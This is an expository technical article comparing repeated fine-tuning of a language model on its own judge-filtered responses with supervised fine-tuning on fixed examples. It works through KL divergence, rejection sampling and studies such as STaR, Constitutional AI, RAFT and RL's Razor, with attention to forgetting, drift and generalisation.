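# Repeated fine-tuning on a language model's own aligned responses, compared with memorising fixed examples

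## Supervised fine-tuning, self-generated responses and memorisation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller body of text that shows how it should behave (fine-tuning). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), this smaller body of text consists of prompts paired with responses, and the training makes the model more likely to give those responses to those prompts. Some developers write down the behaviour they want in a constitution or model spec, a document of rules and, often, the reasons behind them.

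People or another model can write a fixed set of responses once, or the model being trained can write its own over repeated rounds. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, a judge keeps the answers that follow the rules or repairs those that don't, and developers fine-tune the model on the result. The new model then answers the next batch. Some researchers expect a model trained this way to apply the rules in new situations better than one trained on fixed examples. Others hold that varied fixed examples work equally well, that the benefit comes from the reasons stated in the responses, or that repetition adds little and makes the model's output less varied.

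### How fine-tuning shifts probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of that product, averaged over the training set. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

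loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. SFT differs in its data and its learning rate, which is typically ten to a hundred times smaller.

Suppose a user asks "Do I have diabetes?" and the target response begins with the three tokens "I", "can't" and "diagnose", to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their joint probability is 0.08, so the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The second token accounts for 1.61 nats of that. At its position, the model considers only three candidates, "can't" at 0.2, "think" at 0.7 and "suspect" at 0.1. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution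 Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss for each logit as the token's probability minus its target, where the target is 1 for the token in the training response and 0 for every other token. Here the gradients are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Subtracting them from the logits, which is a gradient step of size 1, changes the three probabilities to about 0.50, 0.39 and 0.10. The probability of "I", "can't" and "diagnose" together rises from 0.08 to 0.20.

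Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one answer also shifts the answers to other prompts. This is why fine-tuning can generalise, and also why it can do damage. The push on a token is larger when the model gave that token less probability. It is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, and 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9. A response sampled from the model consists mostly of tokens that were already likely under the model, whereas another writer's response may contain many that were not.

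Because the target is 1 for a single token, the loss treats every alternative as wrong, even though a response such as "I'm not able to diagnose that" might work just as well as the wording in the example. Xie and colleagues argue that such strict fitting can amplify noise and make a model overconfident.

### The loop and its variants

The loop needs a model, a set of prompts, some rules and a judge, which may be a person, a program or a model. One pass through the loop is called a round.

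1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the judge check the responses against the rules. Keep those that pass, or rewrite those that fail.
4. Fine-tune on the prompts and the resulting responses with the SFT loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model, and stop once the scores level off or too few new responses survive. (An early alignment loop by Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*, stopped when fewer than 30% did.)

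The simplest form of step 3 is rejection sampling, which draws several responses to each prompt and keeps only those the judge accepts or ranks highest. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Keeping the best response to each prompt preserves the mix of prompts, but keeping the best prompt-response pairs overall does not. In his worked example with five prompts, the second method keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another, whose best response scored lower than the best response to any other prompt. Over many rounds, this method would shift the training towards prompts the model already handles well.

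Experiments on the loop differ in where the responses come from. The model's own, or on-policy, responses come from the model being trained, in its current or a very recent state. Outside, or off-policy, responses come from a person or another model. Lambert points out that work on preference tuning often uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include text from a checkpoint saved before the training began.

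The two approaches can also differ in when the responses are written. Developers can collect a frozen batch once and reuse it for all training, or collect fresh responses every round. The model itself may well have written the frozen batch at the start, but its responses change as it trains. An experiment that compares fresh responses from the model with a frozen set of human answers therefore changes both who wrote the responses and when, and either could explain a difference in results.

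A filter selects among responses the model already produces, so it provides no training example for a prompt where every sample fails. Rewriting can supply one, but the result is text the model would seldom have produced unaided. Each round of fine-tuning can restart from the original model or continue from the last one. Earlier rounds affect the new model through the responses it is trained on, but their effects also remain in the weights if training continues from the last model.

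Rewriting is often combined with context distillation, in which developers generate responses with the rules in the prompt and then train the model on those responses with the rules removed. In a newer, related method called on-policy self-distillation, the model answers without the rules, and a copy with the rules in its prompt scores every token of the answer. In the general version that Lambert describes, which uses a separate teacher model, the signal for a token is its log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the student. In self-distillation, the copy with the rules acts as the teacher. If the copy gives "can't" a probability of 0.6 and the plain model gives it 0.2, the signal for that token is ln 3, or +1.10. If the copy gives "think" 0.3 and the plain model gives it 0.7, the signal is −0.85. Because every token is scored, the model can learn even from a bad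 answer that a filter would discard.

### KL divergence and reinforcement learning

Researchers usually measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the distance of one probability distribution from another in nats:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the old model gave "can't", "think" and "suspect" probabilities of 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10, and the new one gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. KL(new ‖ old) is 1.64 nats, because the new model often produces a token that the old one almost never did. KL(old ‖ new) is only 0.67 nats, because it weights that token by its old probability of 0.01.

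KL divergence also measures how much a filter would change the model's distribution of responses. If the judge passes a share s of the model's responses to a prompt, the divergence of the distribution of passing responses from the model's own, KL(filtered ‖ model), is exactly −ln s. That is 0.69 nats when half pass and 2.30 when one in ten does. As the pass rate rises over the rounds, the distribution of passing responses gets closer to the model's own, whereas a fixed set of outside answers stays the same.

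Reinforcement learning (RL) is the third arm in most comparisons of fine-tuning methods. The model samples responses, a reward function scores each whole response, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. In RL from human feedback (RLHF) the score comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for the update. SFT, by contrast, only ever raises the probability of given text. Many RL set-ups also charge the model for moving away from its starting point, and maximise

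expected reward − β · KL(model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the price. Lambert derives from this a neat contrast. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising KL(data ‖ model), because the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which training does not change. Maximising the RL objective is equivalent to minimising KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the starting model's distribution with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). SFT thus averages over the responses in a dataset and RL over the model's own. The loop sits between them, with SFT's loss and RL's source of text.

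### From STaR to RAFT

Three papers from 2022 and 2023 set the pattern, though one of them contains no loop.

| | STaR | Constitutional AI (supervised stage) | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The current model | A separate model, already fine-tuned to be helpful | The current model |
| Judge | A match with the known answer | The writing model, guided by 16 principles | A reward model |
| Filter or rewrite | Filter, then a second try with the answer as a hint | Rewrite | Filter |
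| Rounds | Until accuracy levels off | One | Until the reward converges |
| Fine-tuning starts from | The original model, every round | A pretrained model | The last round's model |

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to reason in writing before it answered. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples, had it write a rationale and an answer for each question in a dataset, and kept the rationales that led to the correct answer. They fine-tuned on these, restarting from the original model each round to avoid overfitting. Because the loop stalls once the model solves no new questions, they added a step for the questions it got wrong. They put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, sampled a new rationale, and left the hint out of the training pair, as in context distillation. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model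 reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. It also scored 12.5 points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly, but that baseline wrote no rationales, so the gap combines the benefit of written reasoning with any benefit of the loop. Zelikman and colleagues also related their method to RL. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, wrong answers contribute nothing to the RL gradient, and filtering them out has the same effect.

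In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic added written rules to the process. A helpful but not yet harmless model answered 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It then criticised its answer under a randomly drawn principle and revised it, repeating this until each prompt had four revisions. The developers fine-tuned a pretrained model for one pass on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The revisions were not strictly the trained model's own responses, because a different model had written them. Human raters found the result more harmless than the purely helpful model, but less harmless than a model trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. A second stage, using RL, produced the larger gain. Bai and colleagues mention in passing that they dropped an earlier context-distillation step because RL improved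 the models so much more.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed the loop as a simpler substitute for PPO. For each prompt they sampled K responses, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the current model on the winners and repeated. They generated new samples from the improving model because, in the theory of learning from fixed data, a predetermined dataset has to contain whatever the best possible model might do, and they argued that there are too many possible responses for this to be feasible. The method also needs only one model in memory at a time, while PPO typically needs four. They optionally subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, using KL(new ‖ initial) because this direction discourages responses the initial model would almost never have given.

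### Memorisation, generalisation, forgetting and drift

Developers might teach a model the rule "do not give a diagnosis, and say why" by training it on a thousand questions in which adults describe a rash and ask what it is. Each target response declines to name a condition, explains that a written description cannot replace an examination of the skin, and suggests seeing a doctor.

The model has learned the trained task if it responds the same way to new rash questions from the same source. This is the easiest test to pass, and passing it doesn't show whether the model learned a rule or a habit. The raters in *Constitutional AI* held conversations that resembled the training data, so their scores mostly measure success on the trained task.

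Testing whether a model has generalised requires cases that differ from its training examples. For instance, a parent might describe a child's cough, or a user might ask for help with a letter to a friend and want the sentence "what you have is probably…" completed. A model that has generalised from examples of declining to diagnose a rash still declines, and gives a reason that suits the new case. A model that has memorised fits the training examples without learning a rule that works on changed ones. It might name the illness because a cough looks nothing like a rash, or it might decline and explain that it cannot examine the skin. It might also decline when it should answer, as when someone whose doctor has already diagnosed eczema asks what eczema is, because the question resembles the training prompts. Lambert repeats a prominent claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises, and the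 evidence for that claim comes from tests with changed cases.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. A model might apply the rule flawlessly to rashes, coughs and letters yet solve fewer mathematics problems than before. Medical questions would not reveal this loss, so the test is to run the same older benchmarks before and after training.

Drift is an unintended change in behaviour or values that builds up over rounds. For example, a model might decline to diagnose after one round, end every health answer with reassurance by the fifth, and avoid talking about illness at all by the tenth. A judge that checks only for a diagnosis and a reason would pass every step, so a test for drift must ask the model the same wide set of questions after each round. KL divergence from the starting model can't be used to isolate drift, because it rises with both intended and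 unintended changes. Bai and colleagues saw something similar within a single run of RL, where overtrained models became too harsh and added stock phrases of comfort to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

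## The case that a model's own responses change it less

A response can follow a rule such as "do not give a diagnosis, and say why" in two sentences or ten, and can recommend a doctor, a pharmacist or a clinic. Many distributions of responses therefore follow the rule perfectly, and some are much closer to the original model's than others. Supporters of the loop argue that training on the model's own accepted responses leads to one of the closest, whereas training on a fixed set of someone else's answers moves the model towards those answers, however far they are from what it would have written. Because the model uses the same weights for all prompts, a smaller change on the training prompts should also mean less change elsewhere.

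### The nearest distribution that follows the rule

Let p be the model's distribution of responses to one prompt, S the set of responses the judge accepts, and s the pass rate, which is the total probability that p gives to S. The problem is to find a distribution q that contains only accepted responses and has the smallest possible KL(q ‖ p). For any response y in S, p(y) equals s · p(y | S), where p(· | S) is the original model restricted to accepted responses and rescaled to sum to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

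KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | S)) − ln s

The second term doesn't depend on q. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the restricted model. The restricted model is therefore the unique solution, and the minimum is −ln s, as already given, or 1.2 nats when 30% of responses pass. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal point out in their proof of the result in *RL's Razor* (2025).

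The effect is easier to see one token at a time. In the earlier example, the model continued "I" with "can't", "think" or "suspect", at probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the responses that continue with "can't" and 15% of the rest. The pass rate is then 30%, and among accepted responses the three words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Training on many accepted samples pulls the model towards those values, while training on a single fixed answer that begins "I can't" pulls it towards 1, 0 and 0. Later in the response, the model might choose "doctor" with probability 0.6 and "dermatologist" with probability 0.4. If that choice doesn't affect the verdict, accepted responses contain the two words in their original proportions, so the average gradient at that position is zero. A fixed answer containing "dermatologist" makes that word more likely on every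 pass through the data, even though the rule doesn't concern which word the model uses.

At the other extreme, a model can memorise one response y and give it every time. KL(q ‖ p) is then −ln p(y), which is also the SFT loss on y before training. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements. They assume that responses are 100 tokens long and that the original model gave its own tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.8 and another writer's tokens 0.5.

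| What the trained model produces | KL(new ‖ old) |
|---|---|
| Every accepted response, in the original proportions | 1.2 nats |
| 1,000 of its own responses, equally often | 15 nats |
| One of its own responses | 22 nats |
| One outside response | 69 nats |

Memorising one of its own responses changes a model much less than memorising someone else's, but still far more than learning the restricted distribution. Training on a frozen batch of the model's own responses doesn't prevent memorisation, and enlarging the batch helps only slowly, since memorising 1,000 responses moves the model just ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, less than memorising one. Fresh samples counteract memorisation because the next draw may contain "doctor" where the last one contained "dermatologist", and the two updates tend to cancel out. One or two passes of ordinary fine-tuning seldom produce complete memorisation, so only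 experiments can show where a real run falls between memorising the responses and learning the distribution.

In this idealised case, repeating the loop doesn't change the distribution it approaches. If one round moves the model halfway to the restricted distribution, the pass rate rises from 30% to 65%, but the odds between any two accepted responses stay the same, so the next round has the same target. Shenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that alternating between filtering the model's responses and fitting the model to what remains converges to the closest rule-following distribution the model can represent. They present the theorem as an account of RL with a reward of 0 or 1, but the loop uses the same two steps. The theorem assumes a mathematically convenient family of models (an exponential family) that contains a perfect solution, and they acknowledge that neural networks don't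 generally form such a family.

The argument also depends on the pass rate. When one response in a thousand passes, even the nearest solution costs 6.9 nats.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that, of all the ways to solve a new task, RL favours those closest to the original model, a principle they call "RL's Razor". They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained some copies with RL, using a reward for correct answers only and no KL penalty, and others with SFT on fixed demonstrations. For mathematics and chemistry, the demonstrations were correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Across dozens of training settings, they compared accuracy on the new task with scores on six older benchmarks, including tests of common sense, instruction-following and programming.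 With RL, scores on the older benchmarks barely moved as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, which was most severe after training on mathematics.

To find out what determined how much a model forgot, the researchers built a toy task small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. In ParityMNIST, a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothing, then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. If the network initially gave each of the five even digits equal probability, learning to always answer 0 would produce a KL divergence of ln 5, or about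 1.6 nats, from its original answers, while keeping the equal probabilities would produce none.

On the parity task, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, whether the network had learned by RL or SFT. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while no measure of how far the weights had moved explained more than 58%. The fit was looser in the language models (R² = 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates.

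They then calculated, for each image, the distribution of correct labels closest to the original network's answers, and drew SFT labels from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL, which is strong evidence that the choice of data matters more than the choice between SFT and RL, at least in this toy setting. SFT on answers from a network already trained with RL matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. The oracle labels came from a distribution fixed before fine-tuning, so the data didn't need constant refreshing here. But samples can cover ten possible labels much more easily than the possible wordings of a 100-token answer.

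The derivation above minimises KL(new ‖ old), whereas Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from KL(old ‖ new). The second is infinite if the new model gives zero probability to any answer the old one sometimes gave. If the new model leaves 1% of its probability on rejected answers, and the original pass rate was 30%, the smallest possible KL(old ‖ new) is 2.6 nats and the smallest KL(new ‖ old) is 1.1. The same distribution achieves both minimums, because keeping the original proportions within the accepted and rejected groups minimises both divergences. In the toy experiment, KL(new ‖ old) predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(old ‖ new), with an R² of 0.93.

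Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own responses and learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses from the model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed outside responses | SFT | SimPO |

GRPO is an RL algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The source of the responses therefore had a large effect on forgetting, and learning from wrong answers had little.

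The 1–0 Reinforce arm is closest to the loop. As Zelikman and colleagues observed about STaR, RL with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones gives the same update as training on the correct answers alone. The method thus amounts to SFT on accepted responses, with a new sample from the current model for each update instead of each round. It differs from keeping a single response per prompt only in giving more weight to prompts the model often answers correctly, because they supply more accepted samples.

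The test varies both who wrote the responses and when they were written, and it has no arm trained on a frozen batch of the model's own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) included such an arm, and training on the frozen batch still caused severe forgetting.

The derivation allows for some outside responses to be less harmful than others, since another writer's distribution might lie close to the model's own. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. This result fits the derivation but is only suggestive, because the two fine-tuned models also differed in other ways.

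### The two-mode account

The direction of KL divergence seems at first to predict the opposite result, that a model should lose old behaviour more readily under RL than under SFT. The SFT objective, KL(data ‖ model), penalises a model heavily for missing anything in the data, which encourages it to spread its probability widely. The RL objective, KL(model ‖ target), allows a model to concentrate on one peak of the target and ignore the rest.

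Chen and colleagues resolved this puzzle with a simulation using bell curves. In the target, 75% of the probability was in an old peak, which represented what the model already knew, and 25% was in a new peak, which represented the new task. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap between the model and the old peak, and stopped once the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a model made of a single bell curve had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. Its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective, as the simple reasoning predicts. They then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old peak and the other between the peaks. The RL objective moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first largely intact. The SFT objective stretched the second curve and drew probability away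 from the first to cover the new data, which reduced the old overlap by 0.12. With a lower learning rate, SFT failed to reach the new peak. A pretrained language model has many kinds of behaviour, so Chen and colleagues argue that the two-curve version is closer to practice. RL also caused forgetting when they placed the new peak farther from the model's starting point, which agrees with the derivation's dependence on the pass rate.

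Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) proved theorems about this picture in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Suppose the peaks don't overlap, the model already represents both correctly, and training can change only β, the share of probability on the old peak. The SFT loss on new data is then ln[1/(1 − β)] plus a constant, so it keeps falling as β falls to zero. If β starts at 0.75, removing all probability from the old peak lowers the loss by 1.39 nats. Under KL(model ‖ target), with a target that gives the old peak 0.75, the same change would add 1.39 nats.

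Much of this contrast arises because the second objective's target includes the old behaviour, while the first uses only new data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if old examples make up a share λ of the SFT data, the model keeps exactly that share on the old peak. In language-model training, a target that preserves old behaviour usually comes from a KL penalty. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL caused little forgetting even without this penalty, and Chen and colleagues found the same except when they trained Llama models on instruction-following. These theorems therefore can't be the whole explanation.

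The picture of two peaks also leaves out the prompt. The peaks compete for probability within one distribution, whereas answers about medicine and algebra are given to different prompts and interfere only through shared weights. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that how a shift on one set of prompts damages performance on another remains unexplained.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

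Chen and colleagues tested the proposed law in their own experiments and found a weaker relationship. Across models, methods and tasks, KL(old ‖ new) had a correlation of 0.52 with the average drop in performance on other tasks. RL always had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. They also tested two forms of SFT, one on a frozen batch of the model's own accepted answers and the other on a larger model's answers. In four of the six published comparisons between these two, the form with the larger divergence had the smaller drop. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, training on the model's own answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while training on the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points.

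The overall correlation is a harsh test of the law because it pools tasks with very different divergences. On an arithmetic game called Countdown, RL produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama 3.2 1B without reducing its performance on other tasks, while a divergence of only 3.0 accompanied a 14-point loss on MMLU. Shenfeld and colleagues claimed a relationship within a given task, not one scale for all tasks. But the reversals between the two forms of SFT occurred within tasks, so pooling can't explain them. Noise may explain some of these reversals, since Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

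Other experiments support a loose relationship. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes fine-tuning chat models on school mathematics with settings that ranged from mild to aggressive. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently once the divergence reached about 0.3 nats per token. Larger models lost less, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

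*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a KL penalty reduced forgetting in some cases but not in others, which suggests that divergence may not be the main cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on invented news reduced the mathematics score of Qwen 2.5 3B from 37.2 to 23.9, but with the penalty the score fell only to 36.2. After training on biomedical documents, the score was 28.2 with the penalty and 29.7 without it. Having each model rephrase the documents before training on them didn't reliably reduce forgetting either. In Qwen3-8B, training on the rephrased news lowered an instruction-following score to 49.9, compared with 75.5 after training on the original text. The wording was the model's own, but the facts were new to it, so it may still have assigned parts of the text a low probability.

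The data researchers use to measure divergence may matter too. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and reports that penalising KL divergence on such data works better than training on it again. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because no one can list everything a model could do before. This is practical, but it measures the damage to earlier abilities only indirectly.

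Other factors seem to matter alongside divergence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on science questions, RL preserved more of its original internal circuits than SFT and caused less forgetting, but the model learned the task more slowly. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which studies models that control robots, reports that RL on the model's own attempts was not enough to avoid forgetting, and that a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, were also important. Divergence helps explain why RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but it isn't precise enough to rank every pair of datasets.

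### Sparse updates in self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation scores every token instead of having a judge grade the whole response, which could change more of the model or less. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) analyses this by treating reasoning as a walk through a graph. Each node is a step in an argument, and steps that differ only trivially, such as two ways of writing an equation, are grouped into clusters. The pretrained model already moves well within clusters but seldom makes the conceptual leaps between them.

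In their version of self-distillation, the model generates its own walk, while a copy is given a hint listing the leaps on one correct path. The hint raises the copy's probability for those leaps. At every other node, the copy and the model assign the same probabilities, so the gradient there is zero. SFT on a complete correct path makes every move on that path more likely, including trivial moves where another choice would have worked equally well.

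Two theorems follow when the model learns several tasks in sequence. Under self-distillation, the guaranteed success rate on an earlier task still holds after any amount of later training, and the correct leaps for that task never become less likely. SFT pushes the probability of old paths that conflict with the new task towards zero, though other old paths can remain. In a small experiment, Uemura and Suzuki trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then on probability. Its algebra performance was preserved under self-distillation but dropped sharply under SFT.

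The first theorem depends heavily on an assumption that Uemura and Suzuki call strong, which is that tasks conflict only over trivial moves. Self-distillation does not change those moves. In alignment, the copy might receive a whole constitution instead of a list of leaps. This could change the tone and content of a response at many tokens, in which case the updates would no longer be sparse. The comparison also changes two things at once, since self-distillation uses the model's own walks and sparse hints, while SFT uses given paths and supervises every step.

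The filtered loop falls between these methods, because it applies the SFT loss to complete responses that the model wrote. The average update is zero wherever the choice of token doesn't affect the verdict, as with "doctor" and "dermatologist", but training on any single response still makes all its tokens more likely. A small or fixed batch could therefore cause the kind of overwriting that Uemura and Suzuki attribute to SFT.

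Leaving most of the model alone also has a drawback. In their analysis, self-distillation keeps some of the pretrained model's trivial mistakes, which limits its success on a task, while SFT on complete paths can correct those mistakes and approach perfect accuracy. Training on the restricted distribution also preserves flaws. If nine in ten of a model's accepted refusals give a poor reason for declining to diagnose, and the judge accepts poor reasons, nine in ten will still give a poor reason after training.

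### From forgetting less to generalising better

Lambert says the four-way test explains a difference in "generalization performance", but Shenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out questions from the training task and scores on unrelated older benchmarks. Neither measure tests whether a model can apply a newly learned rule to a changed case.

A model can forget less without generalising better. For example, it might learn to decline whenever an adult describes a rash, yet respond exactly as before to a parent who describes a cough. It would perform the trained task perfectly and forget nothing, but it wouldn't have generalised at all. Taken literally, the principle of least change even favours this outcome, because the smallest change that satisfies the training prompts leaves every other response the same.

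To generalise, a model must change its outputs on prompts outside the training set. If forgetting were defined as any change in outputs on earlier data, and that data included questions about coughs, the model's new caution about coughs would count as forgetting. An evaluator has to decide which changes are desirable before using divergence to judge whether training went well.

There are still plausible reasons to expect a connection. Applying a rule to an unfamiliar case takes skills the model already had, such as understanding the question and recognising which facts matter, and a model that has lost them will probably apply the rule badly. The model's own accepted responses may also draw on a general habit of caution it already has across many topics. Strengthening that habit on questions about rashes could carry over to questions about coughs more easily than copying another writer's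 phrases would. This is a hypothesis about how the weights represent behaviour, which the derivation does not cover.

Results outside the training task are also more mixed than the theory suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* argues that RL strengthens every valid strategy the model has, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. But in the same paper, the SFT version of Qwen3 scored higher than the RL versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training data.

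Uemura and Suzuki give a formal counterexample to the inference that a model which succeeds at its task and retains its earlier abilities will also generalise. Suppose the pretrained model almost never takes one of the correct paths. Self-distillation from the usual starting point can then reach high accuracy without ever visiting the steps beyond that path, because the model trains only on walks it actually takes. The model usually fails when started from one of those later steps. The amount of training needed to avoid this grows at least in proportion to how rarely the pretrained model enters the path. A model that learns only from its own answers about rashes could likewise remain untrained on situations those answers seldom reach, and neither its accuracy on rashes nor its scores on older benchmarks would reveal the gap.

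## The case that varied fixed examples generalise too

Other researchers accept that SFT often fails when a task changes, but they blame the examples rather than the method. They argue that a fixed dataset produces a rigid model when its prompts are too alike, its responses leave out the reasoning, or it has too few responses to each prompt. With better data, they say, SFT generalises about as well as RL, and the model doesn't need to write new responses during training. Much of this work is a response to "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", a January 2025 paper whose title became a slogan.

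### A card game and a navigation task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images, on two tasks whose rules they could change. In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through city streets and chooses an action at each step. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt included the current rule, so a model could adapt by reading it.

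The researchers first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the percentages of card games the model solved and navigation steps it chose correctly under the changed rules.

| Test with a changed rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
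| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The results were similar when appearance changed. RL training on black suits raised the model's success with red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. RL training on routes in New York raised its success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

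The slogan treats forgetting and failure to generalise as one outcome, while this report separates them. The checkpoint could already navigate with relative directions 80.8% of the time, so the fall to 1.3% is forgetting as well as a failure to generalise. By contrast, RL gained only three or four points on the changed card game.

Unlike SFT, RL also used a checking program that gave the model feedback on each answer and let it try again. In a separate comparison on the text version of the card game, RL improved performance under the changed rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. Feedback therefore seems to account for much of RL's gain, though it doesn't explain why SFT made the model worse. Without an initial stage of SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to score. But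 when Chu and colleagues started RL from a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the changed rule.

### Fixed prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace the failure to prompts that never vary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct answers, without any reasoning, for the card game and for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban examples always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as the digits 1 to 4. Both models solved more than 90% of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed moves.

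The researchers then built a "fake" version of the test to find out what the models were doing. Its prompt asked for digits, but the scoring accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, so the models could still play Sokoban well but were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. The same test on the card game gave the same result for Llama but not for Qwen, which solved only 1% of the fake version.

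Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to vary the prompts, by naming the four moves with random words in every Sokoban example and giving the face cards several different values. The other was to replace the bare answers with worked reasoning. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban, same rule | Sokoban, moves renamed with random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, same rule | Cards, J, Q and K = 5 | Cards, J, Q and K = 11, 12 and 13 |
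|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompts, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, fixed prompts, worked reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, varied prompts, worked reasoning | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

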